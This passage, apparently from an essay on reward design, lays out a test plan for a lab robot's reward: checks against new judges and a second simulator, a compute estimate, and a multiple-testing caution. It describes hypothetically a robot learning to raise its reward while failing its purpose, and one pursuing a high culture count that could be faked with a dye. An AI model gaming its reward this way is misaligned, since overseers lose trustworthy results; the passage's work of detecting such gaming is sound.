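| Use new judges and measured outcomes | The reward rises while their scores stay flat or fall |
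| Change the learning algorithm | The reward loses its advantage over simpler rewards |
| Copy the robot and change the seed | Only a few of the copies do well |
| Move to the second simulator | The useful skills or the habit of acquiring them disappear |

The designer would have to decide in advance how large each effect must be. The candidate reward would then be compared with a reward for living cultures alone, a reward for learning progress alone, and a hand-written reward that uses knowledge of which assay will arrive. The last would show roughly how well a robot could do with perfect foresight. Four rewards, four learning algorithms and ten seeds make 160 lives. If each life lasts ten simulated years and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, they would take 16 machine-years, not counting any copies or a second simulator.

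The most serious result would be a rising reward with falling scores from new judges, because it would mean the robot had learned to satisfy the reward at the expense of its purpose. The judges should have had no part in training the reward, and at least some of the scores should come from later outcomes, such as whether the assay worked. If a designer tests 20 versions of a useless reward, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The final version therefore needs judges and simulated laboratories that weren't used to test or revise earlier versions.

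Passing the test would show that a reward worked for several learners in simulated laboratories whose futures the designer had imagined. The designer has to know what will become useful in order to put it in the simulator, so the test can't cover a stepping stone that nobody has thought of. The test also couldn't distinguish a robot whose goal is living cultures from one whose goal is a high count if keeping cultures alive were the only way to raise the count in the simulator. The two robots would get identical scores, and the biologists wouldn't know which one they had until it came across the dye.
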